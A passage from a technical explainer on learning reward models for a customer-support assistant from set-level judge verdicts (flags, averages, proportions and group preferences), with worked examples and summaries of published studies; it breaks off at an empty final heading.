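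Only other sets can correct this mistake. If a reply like the first one appears in a clean set, its suspicion of 0.95 gives it a push of −0.95, which is far larger than any push it gets from a flag. If such replies never appear in clean sets, the mistake persists. It also helps to start with suspicions based on some evidence, for instance by asking the judge to guess the worst reply in each of the first few hundred flagged sets.

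The softmax-weighted sum also reinforces itself through its weights. Because they depend on the suspicions, training can raise P by shifting weight towards the reply that is already most suspected. Jia and colleagues derive the size of this effect and show that it grows as α shrinks. For the five replies with α = 0.2, it is large enough that a flag would lower the suspicions of the four less suspected ones. Treating the weights as constants when calculating the update removes the effect. In a controlled comparison, this raised the model's average score for locating errors from 62.5 to 64.3 out of 100.

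### What set verdicts can reveal about single members

Whether a learner can identify the bad replies depends on how the sets were formed. The main positive result, from Blum and Kalai's *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), applies when the replies are independent draws from one distribution. Their method takes one reply at random from each set and gives it the set's label. A bad reply always gets the right label, while a good reply gets the wrong one with a fixed probability, which is 62% in the example with sets of 20. This reduces the problem to ordinary learning with one-sided label errors. An algorithm that can efficiently learn a type of classifier despite such errors can therefore also learn it from flagged and clean sets.

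Sabato and Tishby object that independence is implausible in most applications, since a set usually describes one object whose parts are related. Without assuming independence, they prove that the number of sets a learner needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest set. But their result covers predicting set labels, and they give an example of why it can't extend to individual members in general. If every set contains at least one bad reply and one good one, the judge flags every set, so its verdicts can't be used to tell good replies from bad ones.

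Doran and Ray found a condition that rules out such cases. Every kind of good member has to appear in clean sets at least some minimum fraction of the time, which they call γ. They give the example of a search for photographs of spoons. If spoons and forks always appear together, no learner could tell from the labels which object the user wants. If forks sometimes appear alone, the learner can find a classifier that makes no mistakes on the clean sets and disagrees with as few flagged labels as possible. The amount of data that guarantees success grows slightly faster than 1/γ. For independent replies with a 5% error rate, γ is 0.38 in sets of 20 and 0.006 in sets of 100, so guaranteeing success takes at least 60 times as much data for the larger sets.

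The condition also implies that a missed bad reply does more harm than a false flag. A false flag only adds to the wrong labels that good replies already carry, and Doran and Ray note that their proof allows for it. A missed bad reply puts a bad example among those treated as certainly good during training. Carbonneau and colleagues report that one early method, Diverse Density, can perform poorly because of a single such member in a clean set, whereas methods that average over the members are more robust. Viola and colleagues note that Diverse Density is built on noisy-or, so a company that uses noisy-or should tell the judge to flag a set when in doubt.

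With independent replies, the company can even estimate how well a detector works on single replies without labelling any. The share of flagged sets reveals the error rate, since 64% of sets of 20 implies that 5% of replies are bad. Clean sets supply a pure sample of good replies. Suppose the detector marks 4% of the replies in clean sets as bad and 8% of all replies. If T is the share of bad replies that it catches, then

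0.08 = 0.05 × T + 0.95 × 0.04

which gives T = 0.84. *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (2019) builds a training method on the same general possibility, by estimating the member-level loss without bias from set labels alone. The estimate of T is fragile, though. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the 8% figure by 20, so a measured 9% would have implied an impossible catch rate of 104%.

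Choosing a model only by how well it predicts the judge's flags can give very poor results, as Vanwinckelen (2017) shows in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*. In her example, one member in seven is bad and half the sets contain a bad member. Detector A marks 90% of bad members and 80% of good ones as bad. Detector B marks 20% of bad members and 30% of good ones as bad. The table gives the share of correct labels for two ways of arranging the same members into sets.

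| What the detector has to label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Single members | 30% | 63% |
| Sets, if clean ones hold five members and flagged ones hold one bad and one good | 49% | 30% |
| Sets, if clean ones hold one member and flagged ones hold one bad and five good | 60% | 78% |

Detector A labels sets better than the other detector in the first arrangement and worse in the second, although neither detector has changed. In a simulation of 500 random problems, Vanwinckelen found that accuracy on sets and accuracy on members generally rise together, but one doesn't determine the other.

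Even member-level accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a reward here. Detector B reaches 63% mainly because most replies are good. It marks good replies more often than bad ones, so a policy penalised by its marks would drift towards bad replies. Detector A is much less accurate, but it penalises bad replies slightly more often than good ones. A company comparing two reward models should check how much more often each penalises bad replies than good ones, or use the ranking measure, on a few hundred replies that the judge has labelled individually.

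### Step rewards from verdicts on whole attempts

Researchers have applied multiple-instance learning to rewards, but mostly within a single output. An early example is *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022). Each set is a trajectory, a simulated agent's complete attempt at a task, and its members are the individual steps. The label is the total reward for the attempt, so the paper assumes that the steps' rewards add up, rather than using the "any" rule.

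They designed five tasks in which a step's value depends on what happened before. In one, a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key, but the agent's current position doesn't show whether it has. They compared a model that scores each step on its own with three recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. All the labels came from a programmed reward function rather than human judges.

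The key task again shows that the most accurate model on sets can be less accurate on their members. The model that best predicted total reward calculated each step's reward as the difference between two predicted totals. Its average squared error was 0.36 on totals and 0.010 on steps, although the step error varied a lot between runs. A model that predicted each step's reward and added them up had a slightly higher error on totals, 0.39, but an error of only 0.001 on steps.

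Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards. Agents trained with the best reward model performed similarly to those trained on the true reward, and better on two of the five tasks. The researchers suspect that the model's internal memory was easier for the agents to use than the true hidden information. In a separate test on four tasks, they swapped labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, the best model did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels only after they swapped at least 30% of the labels.

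The 2026 work by Jia and colleagues uses the "any" rule. Each set contains the beginnings of one chain of reasoning, and it is flagged if the final answer is wrong. They first tried the maximum rule, which failed because the last beginning is the whole chain, so the model could predict every flag from that member alone. Its scores stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped, which made them useless for finding the error. The softmax-weighted sum avoids this by giving every beginning some weight. They prove that, with a small enough α and under a condition close to Doran and Ray's, the true member labels are the unique best fit to unlimited data. The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches this fit.

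For the main test, they trained models on 445,000 mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The models then had to find the first error in solutions that people had annotated, or recognise that there was none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.2 on average, against 38.1 for the best rival method without human step labels. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.6 against 30.9. When the larger model picked the best of several candidate solutions, it chose a correct one 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the closest rival and 50.2% for a majority vote.

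The larger model's gains are modest and uneven. The best rival scored higher on the two hardest groups of problems, where the new model located the first error in only 15% and 11% of the flawed solutions. The researchers also chose α using one of the four annotated test groups, because they couldn't tell from final answers alone which value located errors best. Without that group, the larger model's lead over its closest rival shrinks from 2.1 points to about 1.

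Final answers don't fit the "any" rule perfectly, since a flawed chain can still reach the right answer. To avoid this problem, Jia and colleagues built another training set from 30,000 solutions with human step annotations. They marked a solution as wrong exactly when it contained an error, then discarded the step labels. A different model trained on these verdicts scored 64.3, close to the score of one trained on every step label. When they replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labelled as correct, the score fell only to 62.0. The method also worked outside mathematics, scoring 46.0 on questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology, compared with 49.5 for training on every step label.

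Neither project tested sets of separate outputs, so their results are encouraging but indirect evidence for the support desk. The same pooling rules apply, and some replies still need individual labels so that settings such as α can be chosen. The maximum rule shouldn't collapse in the same way, because no support reply contains the other seven. Noisy-or assumes independence, which is far more plausible for replies to unrelated customers than for overlapping pieces of one argument.

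Separate replies also have the advantage that the company can put any reply in any set, whereas steps in a solution come in a fixed order and any set that includes a later step also includes all the earlier ones. The company can therefore make sure that good replies of every kind regularly appear in clean sets. It can also show the judge a suspicious reply again with seven replies already known to be fine, and the new verdict will settle whether that reply is bad.

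## When the judge reports an average or a share

A judge may report that about 30% of a batch of replies are rude, or that the batch averages 6 out of 10. Researchers call training on shares *learning from label proportions* and training on average scores *learning from aggregate responses*. A share is just the average of yes-or-no labels, so the same methods cover both. When a batch isn't flagged, we know that no reply in it has the flaw, but an average of 6 could come from four sixes or from two tens and two twos.

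### Fitting the average or fitting every member

The company wants a model f that scores single replies. Suppose it has many sets of k replies, and the judge gives each set an average, ȳ. There are two common ways to measure how badly the model fits:

set-level loss = average over sets of (ȳ − f̄)²

instance-level loss = average over sets and their members of (ȳ − f(xᵢ))²

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's score for reply i, and f̄ is the average of its scores for the set. The set-level loss compares f̄ with the judge's average. The instance-level loss copies the judge's average to every reply, much as label copying gives every reply the set's flag.

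Suppose the judge gives four replies an average of 6, and the model scores them 9, 7, 5 and 3. The model's average is also 6, so the set-level loss is 0. The instance-level loss is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, which is exactly the variance of the model's four scores. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, prove that this always holds for squared error:

instance-level loss = set-level loss + average variance of the model's scores within a set

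This follows from writing ȳ − f(xᵢ) as (ȳ − f̄) + (f̄ − f(xᵢ)) and squaring it. The cross-terms cancel because the deviations from f̄ add up to zero. The variance term doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. It acts as a regulariser, a penalty that pulls a model towards simpler predictions, and the simplest here is the same score for every reply in a set.

For shares, developers often replace squared error with cross-entropy. If α is the reported share and p̄ is the average of the model's probabilities, the set-level version is −α log p̄ − (1 − α) log(1 − p̄).

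The set-level loss pushes every predicted score in a set by the same amount. If the model's average is 5.5 and the judge reports 6, all four scores move up equally. Jia and colleagues point out that plain averaging doesn't separate relevant members from irrelevant ones. The model can learn to tell them apart only by comparing sets, for instance because sets with a sarcastic reply tend to get lower averages. If every set were exactly 30% rude, a model that gave every reply a 0.3 probability of being rude would fit perfectly but couldn't tell rude replies from polite ones. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) shows that under mild assumptions a model that predicts the shares of sets well also labels individuals well, but the sets have to differ.

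### Why copied averages shrink differences

Suppose a reply's quality depends on a single feature x, such as how fully it answers the question. The company has standardised x to mean 0 and variance 1. The score minus the overall average is y = 2x + noise, where the noise has variance 4. The company shuffles 4,000 replies into 1,000 sets of four and gets the average score for each set.

With the instance-level loss, the fitted slope is

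cov(xᵢ, ȳ) / var(xᵢ) = (2/4) / 1 = 0.5

because each reply contributes only a quarter of its set's average, and the other three replies have nothing to do with it. With the set-level loss, the slope is

cov(x̄, ȳ) / var(x̄) = (2/4) / (1/4) = 2

where x̄ is the set's average feature. Averaging shrinks the variation in the feature as well as in the score, so the two effects cancel. The price is more noise, as the table shows.

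| Data and method | Expected slope | Standard error from noise in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 averages of four, set-level loss | 2 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 averages of four, instance-level loss | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| The same instance-level slope multiplied by 4 | 2 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 replies scored individually | 2 | 0.063 |
| 4,000 replies scored individually | 2 | 0.032 |

In general, the instance-level loss recovers 1/k of the true slope from random sets, and its noise variance is k² times smaller. Here k = 4, so it recovers a quarter of the slope with a sixteenth of the variance. Rescaling the slope afterwards also scales the noise back up to its original level.

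When data are scarce, reducing noise justifies some shrinkage. This advantage fades quickly as data increase, according to Javanmard and colleagues' formula for linear models. With four replies per set and five replies per feature, the instance-level loss gives the smaller error unless the variance of the true scores is at least 6.5 times that of the noise. That threshold falls to 1.1 with ten replies per feature and to 0.07 with 100, so the set-level loss is almost always better when data are plentiful.

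The company can also compromise by multiplying the variance penalty by a number ρ between 0 (the set-level loss) and 1 (the instance-level loss). When Javanmard and colleagues trained a neural network on Boston house prices, the best ρ was 0 for sets of 80 and 1 for sets of 240. That data set has only 506 rows, so with sets of 240 a model has at most two averages to train on and can do little better than predict roughly the mean. The number of replies per feature has no clear meaning for a large reward model, so the company should choose ρ using some replies that the judge has scored individually.

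### When the shrinkage matters

The shrinkage isn't peculiar to straight lines. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, derive a general version for random sets. If q is the chance that a reply with a given content is rude, and p is the overall share of rude replies, then the average share reported for sets containing such a reply is

q/k + (1 − 1/k) p

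With p = 0.3 and sets of four, a certainly rude reply gets 0.475 and a certainly polite one gets 0.225. The order is still right, as with copied flags, so the shrinkage does no harm if the company only ranks replies, for instance to choose the best of several drafts to send. It does little harm in a policy update that uses no other reward.

The scale of a reward matters when the company combines it with other rewards. Suppose reply A gains 2 points for politeness and none for accuracy, while reply B gains 1 point for accuracy and none for politeness. A should win by 2 to 1. But if the politeness model was trained on averages of four replies, copied to each reply, and the accuracy model was trained on individual scores, A gets only 0.5 and loses to B.

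Comparisons across prompts can also go wrong, though less obviously, because the loss shrinks only the differences within sets. Suppose each set contains four replies to the same customer message, and replies average 7 for an easy message and 5 for a hard one. A reply 2 points below average on the easy message deserves 5, and a reply 2 points above average on the hard message deserves 7. The instance-level loss keeps the full difference between messages but only a quarter of the difference between replies, so it scores them 6.5 and 5.5, in the wrong order. Mixing set sizes causes a similar problem, because the loss shrinks differences to a half in sets of two and to an eighth in sets of eight.

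Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose a correction called EasyLLP, which replaces each copied share α with k(α − p) + p. On average over random sets, this gives every reply the right label. With p = 0.3, each reply in a set of four gets a label of 1.1 if two of the four are rude, and −0.9 if none are. Labels below 0 or above 1 allow the training loss to fall below zero, and a large neural network can keep lowering it indefinitely without learning anything useful. Ma and colleagues tested EasyLLP on photographs of ten kinds of object, grouped into random sets of 16. It labelled 33% of single images correctly, compared with 93.5% for a set-level loss.

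The corrected loss is also noisy. *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) shows that even for a perfect model, its value varies with how many positive members land in each set. In *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025), Applebaum, Dick and colleagues reduce the noise by using only deviations from the average. They multiply how far a set's share lies from the overall share by how far the model's total for the set lies from its usual value. The variance of the resulting estimate doesn't grow with the size of the set. But the loss can still go negative, and this method reached only 45% in the same image test, so the plain set-level loss remains the safer default for a neural reward model.

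### How large the sets should be

In the table above, 1,000 averages of four are exactly as useful as 1,000 individual scores, although the judge reads four times as many replies. This reflects a general limit. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) proves that with random sets and squared error, the number of replies needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the set size, and that no method can improve on this in general. In earlier guarantees, the number grew with the square or cube of the set size. As with flags, large random sets therefore make sense only if recording verdicts takes real effort or individual scores aren't available.

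The imprecision of human estimates is another reason to keep sets small. If 30% of replies are rude, the true share in random sets of eight has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In sets of 100 it is under 5 points, so a judge whose estimates are often off by five points would hide most of the difference between sets.

### Which replies to put together

The best grouping depends on the loss. Grouping replies with similar content helps with the set-level loss, because the sets' average features then differ more. If all four replies in each set had nearly the same x, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.063 to 0.032, as if the judge had scored all 4,000 replies individually. But replies have many features, and no grouping can match replies on all of them.

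*Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 50,000 simulated samples with 32 features. With sets of ten and a set-level loss, the squared error of the learned coefficients was 0.0082 when samples were grouped by features, 0.0099 when grouped at random and 0.0458 when grouped by label. Sets grouped by label differ from one another mainly along one direction, so their averages reveal little about each feature's separate effect. Ma and colleagues also found that grouping by content helped when sets were larger. With 128 images per set, training with a set-level loss reached 72.9% accuracy on clustered sets and 60.0% on random ones, but with 16 images per set the results were almost equal.

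The instance-level loss works better when the members of each set have similar expected scores, because the average copied to each member is then close to that member's own score. Suppose eight replies have true scores from 1 to 8. If one set contains 1, 3, 6 and 8 and the other 2, 4, 5 and 7, both average 4.5, so every reply gets the same label regardless of quality. Sorting the replies by score before splitting them gives averages of 2.5 and 6.5, and cuts the mean squared error of the copied labels from 5.25 to 1.25.

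Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni (2024) prove in *PriorBoost* that, for linear models, random sets of k samples leave a squared error of at least about (1 − 1/k)² times the squared length of the true coefficient vector, however much data the learner has. For sets of four, that factor is 56%. If the learner instead sorts samples by their true expected scores and cuts the list into blocks, the error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

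The company doesn't know the expected scores in advance, so the PriorBoost algorithm estimates them as it goes:

1. Split the unlabelled replies into several portions, form random sets from the first portion, and ask the judge for their averages.
2. Fit a model to these averages with the instance-level loss.
3. Use the model to predict scores for the next portion, sort by predicted score, and cut the list into sets.
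4. Ask for the new averages, fit the model again using only this portion, and return to step 3.

In simulations with about a million samples and 256 rounds, PriorBoost ended with the same error as training on individual labels, even with sets of 64. With random sets, the error rose steadily as the sets got larger. A variant that kept the data from all earlier rounds learned more slowly and ended with a larger error, because the averages from badly sorted early sets stayed in the training data. The true relationship was linear with only eight features, so the support desk shouldn't expect to match training on individual labels. A company that already has a rough reward model can use it to sort the first portion and run fewer rounds.

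Sorting may also change how the judge grades. A person who reads eight poor replies in a row may start grading them against one another instead of against a fixed standard, and the averages would then understate the difference between good and bad sets. Adding a few replies with known scores to each set would reveal this drift.

### Privacy and the size of sets

Averages are often collected to protect privacy, as with customers' ratings of their support conversations. An average of eight ratings gives limited protection, because anyone who knows seven of them can work out the eighth. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to give a formal guarantee that changing one person's rating can barely change the published result. The parameter ε limits this change, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

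If ratings are 0 or 1, changing one rating moves the average of k ratings by at most 1/k. The required noise has a scale of 1/(εk). For ε = 0.5, that is 0.25 with sets of eight and 0.03 with sets of 64. Larger sets need less noise but leave fewer averages, and they can also increase the shrinkage with the instance-level loss.

Which effect is stronger again depends on the loss and the grouping. In their theoretical study of random sets, Javanmard and colleagues found that individual noisy ratings were best when the loss was close to the set-level loss, and that sets of five, the largest they considered, were best when it was close to the instance-level loss. In a PriorBoost experiment with plentiful data, larger sorted sets helped at every ε, and with sets of 64 the model came close to its non-private accuracy once ε reached 0.3. With random sets, the loss increased with set size. In a second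 test, at ε = 1, the best size for sorted sets grew with the number of samples. Sorting by the actual ratings would leak information through the composition of the sets, so Agarwal and colleagues add more noise when they sort that way. PriorBoost doesn't need this extra noise because it sorts by predictions based on averages that already contain noise.

### Exact counts and language-model rewards

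An exact count contains more information than the set-level loss uses. Suppose the judge reports that exactly one of two replies is rude. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 fit this share perfectly, and so do 1 and 0. But 0.5 and 0.5 imply a 0.25 chance that both replies are rude, while 1 and 0 imply a chance of 0, which matches the judge's count. Ma and colleagues' *moment matching* trains the model to fit these joint probabilities, for pairs and larger groups of replies, as well as the average. It assumes that the replies' labels are independent given their content.

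On the ten kinds of object, moment matching raised accuracy from 75.2% to 84.1% with random sets of 64, but only from 93.5% to 94.0% with sets of 16. The researchers also grouped images of blood cells by patient and used a score that gives all 13 cell types equal weight. Moment matching scored 69.8 out of 100, and the ordinary set-level loss scored 29.1. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its test score, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. A judge who says "about 30%" doesn't supply the exact counts that moment matching needs.

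Recent work on language-model rewards has applied averages and totals to the parts of a single output. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns a reward for each sentence from preferences between whole replies. When the method scored sentences directly and took a plain average as the reply's reward, it scored 40.1%, compared with 44.0% for an ordinary whole-reply reward model. The paper's preferred version uses a weighted sum and scores each sentence by how much it changes the running value. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) studies coding agents that are told only the total reward for a task. Its algorithm chooses how to steer the agent at each turn, using predictions of the reward each choice would bring.

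A reported total can also be split directly. *EBaReT* (2025), a system for bidding on online adverts, keeps the total for a set fixed and divides it in proportion to e^(d/β), where d is a learned score for each member and β controls how even the split is. Suppose four replies average 6, so their total is 24, and their learned scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1. With β = 4, they receive 7.6, 5.9, 5.9 and 4.6. With β = 1, the top-scored reply receives 12.8, which exceeds the maximum on a ten-point scale. The judge sets only the total, so the accuracy of the split depends on the learned scores.

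## When the judge prefers one group of outputs to another

Suppose the support judge reads two groups of replies and reports only that group 1 is better. One way to use this verdict is to break it into comparisons between single replies, with the reply from group 1 winning every time, and then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Another is to have a language model put into words what separates the groups, and score each reply by that criterion. Either can go wrong even when the verdict is right, because group 2 may contain some excellent replies and because the stated criterion may not be the one the judge used. (Models that add up the members' abilities are a further option, but they need many overlapping groups.)

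### Breaking a group verdict into pairs

The direct procedure has five steps:

1. Sample a few dozen replies to one customer message. Replies to different messages would mix the difficulty of the question with the quality of the answer.
2. Turn each reply into a vector and cluster the vectors, so that similar replies end up together.
3. Ask the judge to compare two clusters, or to rank several.
4. Draw pairs with one reply from each cluster, and label the reply from the preferred cluster as the winner.
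5. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs, train the policy on its scores, and start again with new replies.

Zhang and colleagues used this approach in CLRVis (2022). Their judge saw 2,000 states of a simulated robot as points on a map, drew outlines around clusters of similar states and ranked the clusters. Ranking M clusters of S states each gives M(M − 1)/2 × S² pairs of states, so ranking five clusters of eight gives 640. They also tried asking people for the average reward of each cluster, which people found difficult, and asking them to compare two clusters at a time, which worked less well than ranking.

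CLRVis pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, so groups of sizes m and n produce m × n labels. Kompatscher and colleagues draw only max(m, n) pairs, chosen so that every member appears at least once. Groups of 8 and 5 therefore produce 8 labels instead of 40. They first tried using all the pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the behaviour even though much better behaviour exists. They think drawing fewer pairs keeps the reward model from overfitting to a poor reward.

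They observed this in their own trials but gave no numbers, and it could have another cause. Zhang and colleagues also saw policies get stuck, and suspected that the policy was producing too little variety for the judge to compare. To address this, they switched to random actions partway through each episode.

Using fewer pairs is better anyway, partly because forty labels from one verdict aren't forty independent pieces of evidence. Using every pair also gives big groups too much influence, since a verdict on two groups of eight produces 64 labels and a verdict on two groups of two produces only 4. Using max(m, n) pairs instead reduces that ratio from 16 to 4. Dividing each pair's loss by the number of pairs from the same verdict would remove the imbalance.

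### How many of the labels are wrong

Drawing fewer pairs doesn't make the labels more accurate. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution in both groups, with the same standard deviation σ, and the group means differ by Δ. If we take one random reply from each group, the difference in their quality has mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2. The reply from the worse group is actually the better one with probability

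P(wrong label) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by exactly one within-group standard deviation, this is Φ(−0.707) = 0.24. About 24% of the labels are therefore the wrong way round, even though the judge made no mistake.

The error falls quickly as the clusters get tighter. In the table, the means are always 1 point apart on the quality scale, and each group contains eight replies.

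| Standard deviation within each group | Wrong labels | Expected number wrong, out of 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36% | 23 |
| 1 point | 24% | 15 |
| 0.5 points | 8% | 5 |
| 0.25 points | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Despite these wrong labels, a reward model trained on enough pairs ranks replies correctly if the groups differ only in quality. In that case, the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the pairs are (Δ/σ²) × quality, plus a constant, so better replies get higher scores. But the scale of the scores depends on Δ and σ. When Δ is 1 point, a reply that is 1 point better than another gets 1 extra unit of reward if σ is 1, and 4 extra units if σ is 0.5. A company that combines this reward with others should rescale it first.

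The ranking can fail if the groups also differ in something irrelevant. If the replies in the preferred cluster happen to be longer, length predicts the labels, and the reward model will learn to reward length.

Grouping does reduce random error, because a judge's random mistakes on single replies partly cancel across a group. Suppose the random error on each reply has a standard deviation of twice the gap between two uniform groups. The judge would then choose wrongly between two single replies 36% of the time, but between two groups of eight only 16% of the time. Kompatscher and colleagues found slightly fewer mistakes with groups than with pairs in their simulations.

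The clustering method affects how much true reward varies within a group. Kompatscher and colleagues compared three methods on ten sets of robot behaviour. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar clusters, gave groups with significantly less variation than clustering on either of two kinds of flat map, one of which CLRVis uses. Their interface also lets the judge remove an outlier from a group before comparing it.

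Tight clusters will be harder to get with text. Standard methods group replies by topic, and Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that text embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, are unlikely to encode correctness. A reply that quotes a 14-day refund deadline and one that quotes 30 days would probably end up in the same cluster. CLRVis addresses a similar problem by adding the current reward model's internal representation to the vectors, so that states with similar predicted rewards move closer together during training. The support desk could do the same, but an early mistake in the reward model would then affect which replies the judge sees together.

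### What the robot experiments found

Zhang and colleagues compared CLRVis with a version of the method from the 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which the judge compares two single states at a time. On a task called Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a fixed dot, the older method needed 3,345 seconds of the judge's time to reach its best result. CLRVis reached the same level in 1,330 seconds. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to stand on its head, the older method needed 12,489 seconds and CLRVis needed 1,800. A single ranking can produce hundreds of pairs, but many of them are nearly identical, so the judge's time fell only by factors of roughly 2.5 and 7.

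A program made most of these judgments. It discarded small or very mixed clusters, chose from the rest at even steps from the worst to the best average reward, and ranked its choices by that average. A person had timed a few real rankings to estimate how long each one would take. The program had access to the true rewards, but the baseline also had advantages, since its simulated judge never made a mistake and took only three seconds per comparison.

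Results on Reacher were about the same whether the judge was a real person or simulated. The researchers didn't repeat this check on HalfCheetah because it would have taken too much of the person's time, so the 7-fold saving was measured only with the simulated judge. On a third task, Swimmer, both methods quickly learned the intended behaviour and CLRVis had no advantage.

Kompatscher and colleagues ran a larger simulation with six tasks and three kinds of judge. The first compared pairs chosen by an algorithm, and the second compared groups of up to eight, also chosen by an algorithm. The third chose its own groups, using their true average rewards. The table gives the average true reward of five policies for each method, and higher is better.

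| Task | Pairs | Groups chosen by the algorithm | Groups chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Letting the judge choose the groups worked better than plain pairs on every task, but some results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for Walker was 642, larger than the average.

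To combine the tasks, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. On this scale, judge-chosen groups beat pairs by 69.34% (p = 0.009). Algorithm-chosen groups beat pairs by 41.3%, which was not significant (p = 0.11). These percentages make sense only as distances on the rescaled range, not as relative increases, because the reported difference between the two group methods, 28.04%, is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3.

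The group methods also had more labels to learn from. Pairwise comparison produced 400 preferences on average, judge-chosen groups 690 and algorithm-chosen groups 1,209. In the control with equal numbers of preferences, the normalised scores were 0.582 for pairs, 0.920 for judge-chosen groups and −0.003 for algorithm-chosen groups. A label from a group verdict is less useful than a direct comparison if the groups are poorly chosen, as expected when some labels are wrong and many repeat the same information.

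The algorithm chose groups by how much three separately trained reward models disagreed about them:

score = v_between / (r × v_within)

Here v_between is the average disagreement about comparisons across the two groups, v_within is the average disagreement about comparisons inside each group, and r is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's. If v_between is 0.6 and v_within is 0.1, two groups of equal size score 6, while groups of eight and four score 3. The formula favours groups that the models disagree about, but the policy may learn more from others.

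The simulated judge instead spread its comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good. Kompatscher and colleagues explain why this helps a robot learn to walk. If the judge only ever prefers standing to lying down, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still. Similarly, a support judge who only compares rude groups with polite ones won't teach the policy to get refund deadlines right.

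In the evaluation, the ten experts followed the algorithm's suggestions about two-thirds of the time and otherwise chose their own groups. The group interface produced the better hopping robot in seven of the ten sessions, and the four best robots overall. The average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the difference was not significant.

The experts' error rate of 10.8% suggests that they compared fairly distinct groups. If overlap between groups had caused all of these errors, the group means would be about 1.75 standard deviations apart by the formula above. The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round and training the judges well.

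### Stating the difference in words

A label that records only which reply won doesn't show the company what the judge liked. Suppose seven of the eight replies in group 1 quote the correct refund deadline, only two of the eight in group 2 do, and the judge cares only about the deadline. In 42 of the 64 cross-group pairs, the correct reply is labeled the winner. In 2 pairs it is labeled the loser, and in the other 20 one reply is labeled the winner even though both are correct or both are wrong. If the company knew that the deadline was the reason, it could check each reply directly and avoid all 22 bad labels.

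Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed a way to find such reasons automatically. A language model, the *proposer*, reads five texts from each set and suggests how the sets differ. Because five texts can't represent a whole set, the researchers collect 60 suggestions from different samples. A second model, the *verifier*, then tests each suggestion on 400 random pairs with one text from each set. The measure is

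accuracy = chance that the text from set 1 fits the description better than the text from set 2

They tested the system on 54 pairs of text collections for which people had already described the difference. With a smaller version of GPT-3 and no verifier, one of the top five descriptions came close to the human one in only 7% of cases. Fine-tuning the model and adding the verifier raised this to 61%, and using a larger model raised it to 76%.

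Even the right criterion may score well below 100% on this measure. In the normal example with a 24% labelling error, a perfect description of quality would be only 76% accurate, because it would rank the mislabelled pairs correctly and each of those would count as an error.

Two groups usually differ in several ways, and the most obvious difference may be irrelevant. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore give the model a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They measure a description's *validity* as the share of texts in the first set that fit it minus the share in the second. For the refund deadline, validity is 7/8 − 2/8 = 0.625.

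The researchers also built 300 test problems in which the two sets deliberately differed in a way irrelevant to the goal. For example, the goal might be to find the difference in topic between a set mostly about sport and written in English and a set mostly about art and written in French. GPT-4 named the right difference in 27% of cases with both the goal and a verifier, 15% with only the verifier and 8% with only the goal. Newer models should do better, but the same problems remain. The researchers point out that "achieves higher scores" is a valid description of the better of two sets of essays but doesn't explain how their style differs. Similarly, the criterion "is more helpful" doesn't tell a support desk what makes one set of replies better than another.

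When groups are small, a feature can also seem to explain the verdict by chance. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the verdict and appears in half of all replies. The chance that it appears in at least six of eight replies in the preferred group and at most two of eight in the other is about 2%. If the model tests 60 unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one passes is 72%. The company should therefore collect candidate criteria from many verdicts and test them on groups that the proposer hasn't seen.

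*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a newer procedure, used as a baseline for comparing two language models. Another model lists the differences between pairs of their outputs, then summarises or clusters the lists into hypotheses. If both outputs in each pair were replies to the same customer message, this would keep differences between messages out of the explanation.

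### Criteria extracted from preferences

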